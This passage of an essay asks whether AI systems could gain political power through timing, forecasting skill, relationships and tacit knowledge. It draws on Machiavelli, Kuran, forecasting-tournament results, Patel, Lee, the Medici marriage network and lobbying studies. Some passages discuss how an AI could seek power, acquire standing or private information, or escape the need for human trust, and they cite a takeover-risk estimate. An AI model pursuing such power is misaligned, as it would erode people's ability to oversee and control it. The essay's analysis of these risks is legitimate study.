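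A speaker with a sense of kairos fits the words to a moment that has already come. Choosing when to move is a different problem, which the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz discusses in *On War* (1832). He thought a commander needs both *coup d'oeil*, the ability to see at a glance what a situation allows, and the resolution to act on it, in order to cope with constant surprises and poor information. The French term originally meant judging time and distance by eye on a battlefield. Clausewitz widened it to mean quickly recognising a truth that most minds would miss or reach only after long study.

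If long study would lead to the same truth, coup d'oeil is a way of saving time, and someone who can do the study in a few minutes does not need it. The forecaster Robert de Neufville comes close to this conclusion in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He thinks language models lack the tacit knowledge people get from living about how things tend to go. But he now thinks this matters less than he once did, because human forecasters often rely on judgment only where a proper analysis would take too long. A model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, Preseen, so he is not a neutral observer. His point also does not apply to truths that most people would miss however long they studied.

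### The case for luck

In chapter 25 of *The Prince*, Machiavelli guesses that fortune controls about half of what people do. He had noticed that one cautious man succeeds while another fails, and that a cautious man and a rash one may both succeed. He explains this by arguing that people cannot change their character, and prosper only while it suits the times. Pope Julius II was always rash. In 1506 he marched on Bologna before Venice and Spain had agreed to it, and caught them unprepared. Machiavelli, who was following the papal court as Florence's envoy, thought that a more prudent pope would have waited and failed. He adds that Julius would have been ruined if the times had come to require caution, but he died before they did.

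Luck of this kind can look like skill. Suppose 64 leaders are all as rash as Julius, and each faces five crises in which boldness and caution are equally likely to be right. On average, two of them will make the right choice in all five, and their biographers will probably praise their timing.

Machiavelli says that a man who could change his character with the times would keep his good fortune, but he doubts that anyone can. A language model may escape this limit because it can act boldly or cautiously as instructed, but it would still have to identify which approach suits the circumstances.

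The economist Timur Kuran gave a reason to think that nobody can know this before a revolution. In "Now Out of Never" (1991), on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, he argues that people who hate a regime will pretend to support it while opposition is dangerous. Each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must be protesting before he or she will join in. Kuran illustrates the consequences with a society of ten people whose thresholds, in per cent, are:

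0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The first person protests whatever anyone else does, so 10 per cent are protesting. Nobody else will join until 20 per cent are, so the protest stops growing. Now suppose an official insults the second person, whose threshold falls from 20 to 10. The second person joins, which raises the total to 20 per cent, so the third joins too. That makes 30 per cent, so the fourth joins, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. An observer who had seen only the first protester could not have told this society from one in which everyone else's threshold was 90.

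Revolutionaries are as badly placed as anyone else to predict a revolution. In January 1917 Lenin told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution, and the tsar fell within two months. Kuran also cites a poll taken a few months after the Berlin Wall opened, in which 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

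No public record contains people's thresholds for joining a protest, and political veterans don't know them either. Each person knows at most his or her own, and may discover it only when a crowd is already passing by. A government that reads everyone's letters can learn more, and so could an AI system with the same access. But East Germany's secret police had an enormous network of informers and still could not save the regime.

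### Do presidents make their own openings?

Most political openings are smaller than revolutions and easier to see. Scholars of the US presidency disagree about how much presidents help create them. Richard Neustadt, who had worked in Truman's White House, argued in *Presidential Power* (1960) that a president's formal powers achieve little by themselves. He thought real power was the power to persuade, which depends on bargaining, reputation in Washington and standing with the public, and a president can build these up or waste them. One of his main cases is the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe. Truman was unpopular and the Republicans controlled Congress, yet the plan passed in 1948, partly because Truman let General Marshall and the Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg take much of the credit.

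George Edwards replied in *The Strategic President* (2009) that presidents rarely change many minds in Congress or among voters, and that effective ones recognise an existing opening and use it before it closes. Lyndon Johnson's presidency fits this view well. After his landslide in 1964, the Democrats held more than two thirds of the seats in both houses, and in 1965 Congress passed Medicare, the Voting Rights Act and much else. In 1966 the party lost 47 seats in the House, and Johnson got much less of what he wanted afterwards. He is unlikely to have lost his skill with Congress in two years, so the lost seats are a more likely explanation, though the Vietnam War was also costing him support.

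The Marshall Plan is harder for Edwards to explain, but the Communist coup in Prague helped Truman by happening while Congress was considering the bill. We can't know how far his bargaining would have got him without it.

If Edwards is right, much of what a president needs to spot an opening is public. Johnson told his staff to hurry in 1965 because he knew his majority would not last, but anyone could have counted the seats and looked up the date of the next election. If Neustadt is right, some openings exist only for a person whom others already trust or fear, and reading would not give a newcomer that standing.

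### Barak and Edelman's horizon

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) argue that AI systems will not outmanoeuvre humanity with long-range plans, because events are unpredictable. They assume for the sake of argument that someone builds a powerful system that can plan years ahead. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows.

1. People can judge some work on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. They cannot judge a ten-year strategy for a company or a country with any confidence until someone has carried it out.
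2. Predictions get worse with distance. An elaborate weather model easily beats a simple one for tomorrow, but its lead shrinks with each further day, and eventually it does no better than a rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, where many people react to one another.
3. Beyond that horizon, extra intelligence or computing power adds almost nothing.
4. Human leaders will have AI too. A long-range AI planner would therefore face people with AI engineers, analysts and advisers, whose short-range work could be as good as its own.
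5. The planner's remaining advantage would be in long-range strategy, where ability counts for least.

Barak and Edelman compare two hypothetical firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI staff. To get more out of an AI chief executive than a human one, the board would have to follow a strategy that nobody could explain to it, like a chess program's queen sacrifice that makes sense only after checking thousands of variations. They doubt that such strategies work outside games, or that a sensible board would agree to one.

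If an error in describing the present doubles every day, as can happen in a chaotic system, a forecaster whose initial error is ten times smaller can see only about 3.3 days further ahead, because 2 to the power of 3.3 is about 10. An initial error a thousand times smaller adds about ten days. This supports Barak and Edelman's view that nobody can plan a decade ahead by being cleverer, but ten days' warning could be decisive in a leadership contest.

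Their evidence about people is weaker. They cite Swedish test scores, on which doctors score higher than mayors, as evidence that long-range decisions reward intellect less, but medical school admissions distort that comparison. One reader also commented under the essay that the planner needs only one long-range scheme to work, so showing that such schemes usually fail is not enough.

The argument also does not apply to short-range timing. Barak and Edelman expect AI to have a "sweet spot" at time horizons that are not too long, and a whip's decision about whether to hold a vote on Thursday probably falls within it.

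### What forecasting tournaments have found

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a prediction about shorter-term forecasting in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which Alexander quotes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They argued that such events have a high "irreducible error", which no forecaster can remove, and that people are already close to that limit.

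In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that the limit can move, since better polls improve forecasts. But they think forecasting differs from chess, where a machine gains a decisive advantage by calculating faster, because a trained team with fairly simple tools can extract nearly all the information in the data.

This view may be incomplete, because people are inconsistent as well as ignorant, and give different answers to the same question on different days. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a paper on predicting how new ventures will do, argues that using models replaces these individual errors with systematic ones. Averaging a team's forecasts removes much of the inconsistency, which may be why Narayanan and Kapoor specify teams. The models' systematic errors are harder to average away, because a thousand copies of one system might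 all choose the same wrong moment.

Superforecasters, the small minority who did best in tournaments that Tetlock helped to run, are the natural opponents for a test. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with AI systems on a benchmark called ForecastBench, using Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, which covers models up to October 2025, put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017, about a year of AI progress, and projected parity for November 2026. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from them. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median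 forecast on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgment about one-off events.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute is comparing improving machines with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, but the objection is fair, and the institute itself warns that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable with time. *The copier line*, a critique from August 2026, reports that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. On those questions, humans and machines may both be adding little to what the crowd already knew.

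The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by having ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions in the same season. The bots cannot see the professionals' answers. The table gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero would be a tie, from Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's score |
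|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower than the professionals did. At −1.25, the difference is about 1 per cent. The professionals' lead in both 2026 seasons was too small to distinguish from chance. Most bots are still much weaker than the best ones, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer.

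These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction so far. AI has caught up with the best trained teams but hasn't clearly passed them. However, it went from well behind to level in about a year, and we would expect a tie in 2026 whether AI has reached a ceiling or is on its way past them. Alexander, who usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks the next two years should settle the question.

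The tie between AI systems and superforecasters counts against the view that forecasting depends heavily on a feel for events that comes from living through them. If it did, systems without that experience should still be behind. They were behind until 2025, and they caught up through better models and better ways of searching for and combining information. Superforecasters are also a demanding standard, because someone seeking power only has to outguess rival politicians, few of whom have ever had their forecasts scored.

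The tournaments tested whether forecasters could predict an event, but a politician choosing when to act needs to know what difference acting now would make. The spring questions, for example, asked about things like how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter, and all of them resolved within months. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions, of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", about a year earlier, and AI systems did significantly worse on them. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions.

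Even a good conditional forecast may not be enough. Prime ministers tend to call early elections when they expect to win, so early elections may go well for governments even if calling one early does not help. Researchers at the institute are studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows. But a prime minister who holds an election in May never finds out how an October election would have gone, so long experience may not teach this part of timing very well either.

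### Acting without a long forecast

A politician may be able to time things well without seeing far ahead. Lenin did not foresee the fall of the tsar, but he had a party and a programme when it happened. That October, when the new government had lost most of its support, he pressed his hesitant colleagues to take power at once. He needed to recognise an existing opening and have a plan for using it. Johnson also had proposals ready in 1965, since reformers had been bringing versions of Medicare to Congress for years.

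Preparation can replace a good deal of prediction. Suppose a plan needs a particular opening that has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in any given year. Someone with one such plan will usually wait a long time, but someone with 20 plans that depend on unrelated openings has a 64 per cent chance of being able to use at least one within the year, without knowing in advance which it will be.

AI systems are well suited to this way of working because they can draft plans cheaply and watch many situations at once. When Alexander asked one forecasting system about the chances of halving the rate of common colds by 2040, the answer took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. De Neufville describes Preseen's system monitoring Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. Human leaders will have the same tools, as Barak and Edelman could point out, but a cabinet that has to meet before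 it can act may lose much of the benefit.

Recognising an opening is still hard when openings are rare. Suppose one occurs in one week out of 100, and a system classifies 90 per cent of weeks correctly, whether or not they contain an opening. In 1,000 weeks it catches, on average, nine of the ten openings and raises 99 false alarms, so about one alarm in twelve is genuine. The harm from acting on a false alarm ranges from a wasted afternoon for a party whip to possible death for a conspirator. Veterans have the same problem, and hardly anyone gets to practise on more than one coup. Plans also need people and money in place, which a system cannot get just by thinking faster.

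### Where nobody can predict

Unpredictability cannot show both that AI will be a poor strategist and that experienced politicians have a feel for events that AI lacks. If no information available beforehand distinguished the year of the revolution from the year before, then veteran politicians knew nothing about its timing that the books left out. Neither AI, the president nor the leader of the opposition can see the thresholds at which Kuran's ten citizens would join a protest. Who benefits therefore depends on luck, and experience does not improve a person's chances, though being able to keep trying does.

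Timing can be a tacit skill only if there are signs to read and some people read them better than others. Some of these signs are public, such as falling poll numbers or a shrinking majority, and a system that reads the news can follow them. Others appear first in private, when a minister stops returning calls or an ally asks for a promise in writing. Only a politician who already deals regularly with these people can notice such private signs in time.

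## How much of political power is relationships and private information?

A minister who trusts a colleague may warn her of a plot and vote with her against it. The colleague gains information and support, and at that moment she needs little skill to receive either. Several writers on AI think most political power comes from relationships and private information like these. If they are right, an AI system could read people as well as Lyndon Johnson did and still gain little power, because nobody would confide in it or do what it asked. That limit would be reassuring, but it would have little to do with tacit knowledge.

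### Patel on authority and trust

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the case for trust in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026). He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, and someone pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people clearly aren't the most intelligent. Patel suspects that extreme power may be even less correlated with this kind of intelligence than with height.

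Patel argues that power comes mainly from "the authority and trust to get lots of people to collaborate". Trump, for example, is powerful because the US government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people consider that government legitimate. Patel thinks games like Diplomacy and Go mislead us because their designers set out to reward strategic reasoning. He also distinguishes individuals from groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

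He concedes that AI could seek power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he claims that developers currently make AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and that getting better at these tasks is not strongly correlated with power. Arvind Narayanan holds a similar view. Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025) quotes him as saying that power is a property of both the AI system and its environment, and that the environment "is something that we control".

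Patel's argument explains a president's power better than it explains how someone becomes president. In 2016, Trump did not yet have the authority of the office, and he had to beat sixteen other major Republican candidates for the nomination. One of them, Jeb Bush, was a former governor whose father and brother had both been president. Bush had more standing in the party than Trump but lost badly. Trump's fame was a kind of standing too, but his use of it on the debate stage looks more like skill.

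Intelligence can be important to political success even if the most powerful people are not the cleverest. Suppose success depends equally on five unrelated traits, one of which is intelligence, and the person with the highest total in a population of a million ends up in charge. On average, this person will be about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, so about 15,000 people will be cleverer but have lower combined scores on the five traits.

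In the longest reply under the Patel essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter builds on this need for several abilities at once. The commenter argues that among humans, these abilities are spread across different people, and power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the group. A great physicist may be an idiot about social matters, while Trump has little idea of what physics and technology would let him do with his authority. An AI trained on the right data could have both kinds of understanding, and thousands of nearly identical copies could work together on its goals.

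Such copies could replace much of a politician's staff, and they might not betray one another as Dion's friend betrayed him. But they can't vote in the Senate or command a regiment, so the system would still need people's cooperation, or a way to do without it.

Trust also depends partly on ability. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an essay on what makes individuals powerful in a world that people have already organised, argues that a fair share of charm is social intelligence. If so, a system with enough of it could earn some of the trust that Patel treats as separate from ability.

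Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, is much more worried than Patel was in May. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave humans with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. A system that far ahead might not need much trust from people, or might need it only until it could manage without them.

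In November 2026, Patel shortened his timeline for AI. He wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. His reasons, which are how fast AI has advanced in mathematics and how much it already speeds up AI research, don't concern where power comes from.

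In May, one of his premises was that developers train AI on narrow tasks. His follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, weakens that premise by arguing that narrow progress in AI research will lead to systems that are better than humans at everything. That presumably includes winning people over, so AI may gain a politician's skills, which he already thought a digital mind could have, sooner than he assumed. But it would still start without an office or anyone who owed it a favour.

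### Lee, Hayek and the man on the spot

The journalist Timothy Lee argued in the 2023 Understanding AI essay *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* that AI would lack knowledge rather than trust. He began with chess software, which keeps improving as computers get faster because both players can see the whole board and the rules are simple. Most important tasks, such as running an organisation, also take knowledge, and knowledge of one subject, such as French literature, rarely helps with another, such as rocket design.

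Lee concludes that no single AI system will be best at everything. Rocket companies know the most about rockets, so they or their partners will probably build the best AI for rocket design. Armies and weapons makers know how to manufacture weapons and are unlikely to tell a rogue AI. Much valuable knowledge, he writes, is "locked up in the brains and private databases" of millions of people and organisations.

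He takes this idea from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", which attacked socialists who wanted a central authority to plan the economy. Hayek argued that the planners could never collect the knowledge they needed, because it consists largely of facts about particular times and places. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty space on cargo steamers. The shipper relies on knowing which vessel is leaving half empty this week, rather than on a secret theory of shipping. A planning office would receive a report of the empty space only after the ship had sailed.

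Hayek thought markets get around the problem through prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, though hardly any of them know about the mine. Politics has nothing that works as well. A roll call reveals what senators wanted, but only after the vote, and a senator's public promise may be worthless.

Most of the knowledge Hayek describes is tacit only in Harry Collins's relational sense, because someone could get it by telephoning the shipper. Hayek's argument also has less force against someone seeking power than against a planner, because planning an economy well takes millions of local facts, while winning a Senate vote may take a few dozen about the members who might change sides.

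Lee also suspected that AI would level off near human performance on many tasks. He argued that a student who reaches the frontier of physics after 20 textbooks would not become superhuman by reading 200. This prediction has since failed in at least one field, mathematics. Patel's November essay reports that AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. But everything a proof needs is public, so AI can overtake mathematicians without learning what politicians say in private.

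One reader objected in a reply to Understanding AI that computers already do well when information is missing. For example, AlphaStar beat almost all human players at StarCraft, a video game in which each side must guess what the other is building. However, StarCraft has a fixed list of things to build, so a player at least knows what might be hidden, while someone new to a parliament may not know that two members are hiding a quarrel.

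Lee's own forecast also implies that AI will get much of the missing knowledge. If a rocket company builds an AI to design rockets, that AI will have the company's data. An army may refuse to help a rogue system from outside, but it could also face one that it installed itself and gave access to its files. Much then depends on whether copies working for different organisations can share what they learn, which their owners have good reason to prevent.

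### The Medici marriages

Renaissance Florence offers a test of both arguments, because its citizens left extraordinarily many letters and tax returns. In 1434 the banker Cosimo de' Medici returned from exile and took control of the city. To explain his success, *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434* (Padgett and Ansell, 1993) maps nine kinds of ties among 92 leading families, including marriages, business partnerships, loans and friendships. Most of its information came from a book by the historian Dale Kent.

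Families on the Medici side had a median wealth of 20,874 florins, compared with 21,053 on the other side, and most of the Medici's partisans came from old families. These records don't support the belief, held at the time, that the Medici led rising new families against the old rich. The main exception is that the other side had hardly any new families.

The two parties differed much more in how their members were connected. The Medici married into old families from other parts of the city and did business with newer families in their own neighbourhood. These two groups looked down on each other and seldom met, so each depended on the Medici. In the opposing party, the leading families had intermarried so often that several had an equal claim to lead.

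The difference became obvious on 26 September 1434, when Rinaldo Albizzi told his supporters to bring their troops to a square and seize the government. Only some of them turned up, and more drifted away as they talked it over. The Medici's supporters mobilised at once, although Cosimo and his brother were in Venice. The brothers had been sending secret instructions, but their supporters in Florence could not have been responding to Cosimo's facial expressions.

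Network researchers often describe the position of a family like the Medici by its *betweenness*, which is how often it lies on the shortest path between two other families.

1. Take every pair of other families and find the shortest chain of marriages that connects them.
2. If several chains are equally short, work out what fraction of them pass through the family in question.
3. Average these fractions over all the pairs.

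*Why Model Networks?* (Dastranj, 2015) gives the formula and applies it to a small version of the Florentine network. The network has 15 connected families, so each family has 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs of others to consider. For example, two shortest chains, each three marriages long, connect the Barbadori and the Guadagni. The Medici score 1 for this pair because they are on both chains, while the Albizzi score ½ because they are on only one. The totals in the table come from *a foray into network analysis* (2018), and dividing them by 91 gives each family's betweenness.

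| Family | Number of marriage ties | Total over 91 pairs | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medici | 6 | 47.5 | 0.522 |
| Guadagni | 4 | 23.2 | 0.255 |
| Albizzi | 3 | 19.3 | 0.212 |
| Strozzi | 4 | 9.3 | 0.103 |

Juang (2020) points out in *Introduction to Network* that the Strozzi were richer than the Medici and had more seats in the legislature. The Strozzi had two-thirds as many marriage ties as the Medici, but only about a fifth of their betweenness, a measure of how often a family lies on the shortest path between two others. Of the 91 pairs of other families, 35 were connected only through the Medici.

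These numbers are easy to overinterpret. *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences* (2021) compared the real network with random ones in which every family kept the same number of marriages. On a related measure, how close a family is to all the others, the Medici were no more central than expected for a family with six marriages. The result also depends on which families are included. In a larger version of the marriage network, with 90 connected families, the Strozzi score 0.35 and the Medici only 0.26.

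Padgett and Ansell have better evidence than betweenness. They identified a group of families that had regular access to the rest of the elite only through the Medici, and 93 per cent of these families joined the Medici party. This figure may be somewhat too high, because Kent identified the Medici's partisans mainly from letters to and from the Medici. A family with a Medici son-in-law had more reason to write to them, and so was more likely to be counted as a partisan.

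Writers who use the same study disagree about how much credit Cosimo deserves. *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks* mentions the suggestion that the Medici rose partly by skilfully manipulating their marriages. The textbook chapter *Betweenness Centrality* describes their position as an accident and contrasts this with older accounts of Cosimo's tact. Padgett and Ansell are closer to the textbook, arguing that the party formed around Cosimo without any grand design and that he realised what he could do with it only later, during a war with Milan.

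But they also describe what looks like great skill in using it. Cosimo rarely spoke in public and held high office for only a few months in total. When someone came to him with a passionate request, he typically promised to look into it and said little more. Because nobody knew what he wanted, people competed to serve the interests they imagined he had. This "robust action", as Padgett and Ansell call it, kept his options open while his opponents committed themselves.

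They add that this approach will not work for just anyone. People put up with Cosimo's silence because they needed him. They would soon have stopped dealing with a minor wool merchant who was as evasive.

### Reading every letter in Florence

Someone who had read every letter written in Florence up to the summer of 1434, along with the tax registers, could work out much of the city's network of favours. *Patronage, Citizenship, and the Stalled Emergence of the Modern State*, for example, includes a letter from August 1409 in which Donato Acciaiuoli asks for a reduction in his taxes. He writes to a friend who has a say in the matter and appeals to "our intimate friendship".

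The reader might understand the network better than the people in it. Each Florentine saw only some of the letters, and even well-informed people believed a story about class that the tax records contradict. Cosimo himself was slow to see what his connections could do. A stranger can therefore learn from written records which relationships make someone powerful, even when the participants have not described them.

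Some facts would still be missing. Cosimo preferred to act through other people, so historians know very little about which measures he was directly responsible for. Letters also take time to write and deliver, and on the morning of 26 September Albizzi needed to know which of his friends would come to the square. Some of them probably had not decided yet.

The reader's greatest disadvantage would be having no place in the network. Knowing that a fifth of the city owed the Medici money would not make anyone repay it to the reader. Even selling this knowledge to the Albizzi would not have been easy. Padgett and Ansell point out that the Medici's opponents had an obvious way to weaken them, by marrying into their followers' families, but old families considered marriage with new ones degrading. Knowing more about the network would not have helped Albizzi persuade proud fathers to give up some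 of their honour.

### What lobbying clients pay for

Many Washington lobbyists used to work for a member of Congress, and their clients might be paying for their policy knowledge, their skill, or their contacts. In "Revolving Door Lobbyists" (2012), the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen isolated the value of contacts by tracking how the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for a senator changed when that senator left office. The senator's departure makes that relationship much less valuable but doesn't change what the lobbyist knows about health policy or Senate procedure.

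Revenue fell immediately, by 24 per cent on average, and did not recover. The drop was larger when the departing senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees, as one would expect if clients were paying for access. Revenue also fell when the departure was unexpected, so clients were probably not just leaving a lobbyist whose reputation was already fading.

The 24 per cent figure measures the loss of one connection, and former staff usually have others, so relationships as a whole are probably worth more. But the figure does not separate standing from private information, because both lose their value when the senator retires. A former aide can get the senator on the telephone, for example, and also knows that the senator hates being called before ten and will never vote against the sugar growers.

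The economists Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi compared contacts with expertise more directly in "Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?" (2014). They used federal lobbying records from 1999 to 2008, and counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaigns. When politicians moved to committees covering different subjects, the lobbyists connected to them tended to change subjects too. A lobbyist selling expertise in health care would have little reason to start lobbying on defence because a politician they knew had changed committees.

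The researchers also found a group of specialists that even politicians of the other party would listen to. But clients paid a premium more consistently for connections than for expertise.

Prices reflect scarcity as well as usefulness, so these studies do not show that expertise matters less than access for changing a law. A senator's time is scarce, while many people can explain a tax credit. As AI makes explanations cheaper still, the share of lobbyists' fees that pays for access could well rise. Clients may also overestimate what access buys them.

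### What a system trained on text would lack

Arguments from relationships usually combine the claims that standing is not knowledge, that private information is unpublished knowledge, and that building trust is know-how. All three are plausible, but they have very different consequences for AI.

If standing is not knowledge, a system's lack of standing is not evidence about what text contains. People can also transfer standing much faster than skill. A new president gets the powers of the office in one morning, and a company can give an AI system control of a budget by changing a setting. The system could also use the standing of someone it advises. Anyone who relies on its lack of standing for safety is therefore assuming that people won't give it any.

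A widely used AI system may already have something like the Medici's position. Millions of people bring it requests, and most don't know what the others have asked. But they can usually get help elsewhere, and they can talk to one another without going through it. The comparison would be close only if they depended on it much more heavily.

Even a very capable reader can only guess at private information, but a system does not need years of political experience to acquire it, perhaps just access to an organisation's email or a conversation with someone willing to share it. Classified information did not help Tetlock's experts predict what would happen to countries, but a whip can hardly count votes unless members say privately how they plan to vote. Such information also goes out of date quickly, so the system would need to keep receiving it.

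Of the three, only building trust raises the question of tacit knowledge. People trust those who keep promises and secrets, and this advice is widely published. It is harder to know how much to confide in a nervous ally, or when to let a broken promise pass. Letters and memoirs contain many examples of people making these judgments well and badly, so a system trained on text might learn a good deal of this skill.

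Interaction could supply all three, but practice with simulated people could supply only the know-how. A system might learn how to win a senator's trust from a million simulated negotiations, but no real senator would trust it more as a result. It would still have to earn that trust by letting real people see it keep its word over months or years. Cosimo's bank, for example, had been lending to his neighbours long before he needed their support.

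## What can a language model learn from text that its authors never stated?

On 29 November 1963, a week after President Kennedy's assassination, Lyndon Johnson asked Senator Richard Russell of Georgia to join the commission that would investigate it. Russell declined. That evening Johnson telephoned again and told him that the White House had already announced his appointment. Russell objected that he did not like the chairman, Chief Justice Earl Warren, but he served. Johnson recorded the call, and the transcript is now public.

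Johnson does not explain his method in the call, because explaining it would have spoiled it. But a reader can see that he made a refusal embarrassing before Russell had another chance to refuse. A text can contain an example of a skill without any description of it, contrary to the sceptical argument's assumption that what is tacit is not in text.

Manuals and textbooks mostly contain what their authors could state. Letters, diplomatic cables, court testimony and transcripts also record what people did with words, often together with the response they got. Pretraining treats all of this as text to predict. A model can better predict Russell's side of the call if it has learned that he had been Johnson's mentor in the Senate, and how proud people usually talk when they are about to give in, even if neither man mentions these things.

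According to Holistic News' *When the Machine Speaks Well but Still Does Not Know*, the computer scientist Peter Denning thinks that tacit knowledge cannot take a form that computers can process. He points to Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to put all of common sense into a database. After four decades, Cyc had about 25 million entries and still fell well short of a human expert. This is good evidence that people cannot write down everything they know as a list of statements. But it is weak evidence about what a language model can learn, because a model learns from examples of people using their common sense, which nobody first had to turn into statements.

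### Guessing a hidden price

A language model can sometimes predict text better by guessing at something the text doesn't state. For example, suppose a model reads thousands of records of people selling used boats. Each seller has a secret minimum price. On hearing an offer, some sellers say they need to think it over, and some later lower their price. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Low minimum | High minimum |
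|---|---|---|
| Share of all sellers | 50% | 50% |
| Say they need to think it over | 60% | 20% |
| Later make a concession | 80% | 10% |

The records do not show which group each seller belongs to. The model has only the sellers' words and actions, but it can still use the difference between the groups.

1. If it knows nothing about a seller, it should expect a concession 45% of the time, the average of 80% and 10%.
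2. Out of 1,000 sellers, 500 have a low minimum, and 300 of them use the stalling phrase. Another 500 have a high minimum, and 100 of them use it. So 300 of the 400 sellers who stall, or 75%, have a low minimum.
3. Of those 300 sellers, 240 later make a concession. Of the 100 with a high minimum, 10 do. A seller who stalls therefore concedes in 250 cases out of 400, or 62.5%.

A model that ignored the phrase would stay at 45%. The calculation assumes that, among sellers with the same minimum price, those who stall with the phrase concede as often as those who don't. This may well be false of real sellers, for instance if the ones who stall are also more stubborn.

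The less probability a model gives to the text that comes next, the more pretraining penalises it. In this example, using the phrase to predict concessions lowers the average penalty by about 6%. The signal is weak, so the model would need to read a lot of haggling to learn from it.

A model could learn from counting alone that the phrase comes before a concession 62.5% of the time, without anything resembling the idea of a minimum price. But ten such signs, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations, and few archives contain enough examples of every one. Treating all ten as evidence about one hidden quantity, the seller's minimum, takes only two figures per sign, its frequency among low-minimum and among high-minimum sellers. Suppose 50% of low-minimum sellers and 25% of high-minimum sellers mention a deadline, whether or not they stall. If a seller who stalls also mentions a deadline,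 the odds that the minimum is low rise from 3:1 to 6:1, and the chance of a concession rises to 70%. The model can work this out even if it has never seen the two phrases together.

Some evidence suggests that real models organise what they learn in this economical way. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, the philosopher Céline Budding (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in Martin Davies's sense. A system has such knowledge of a rule if something inside it corresponds to the rule and causes its behaviour, without the rule being stored as a statement. Budding cites an experiment in which researchers found where a model linked the Eiffel Tower to Paris and changed the link to Berlin. Afterwards, the model described walking past the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. The one change altered its answers to several questions, which suggests that they all drew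 on the same internal link. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The experiment shows that models have shared internal structure, but it does not show that this structure can capture things nobody wrote, because many authors have stated where the Eiffel Tower is.

Learning to predict text can also teach a model patterns that hold only in its training data. Budding describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark, because every horse picture in its training data had one. A model trained on text about boat sales might similarly learn that people who write formally never lower their price, because the formal writers in its archive happened to be dealers. It would then misjudge a private seller who wrote formally but was desperate for money.

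Models can also be erratic when asked directly about probabilities. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked people and models whether they agreed with a judgment that followed the rules of probability, in three versions that each used a different occupation. Between 36% and 42% of people agreed in each version. A Claude model agreed 61.4% of the time for a firefighter, 1% for a construction worker and never for a butcher. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, agreed most often for the construction worker. Endorsing a judgment is different from using it to predict the next line, so these results do not show how well a model would do with the boat sellers. But they are a reason not to assume that a model does the calculation above reliably just because doing so would lower its penalty.

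### What expert tutors did not say

A more direct test is to give a model records of experts at work and see whether it finds anything the experts left out of their own explanations. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) did this with mathematics tutoring.

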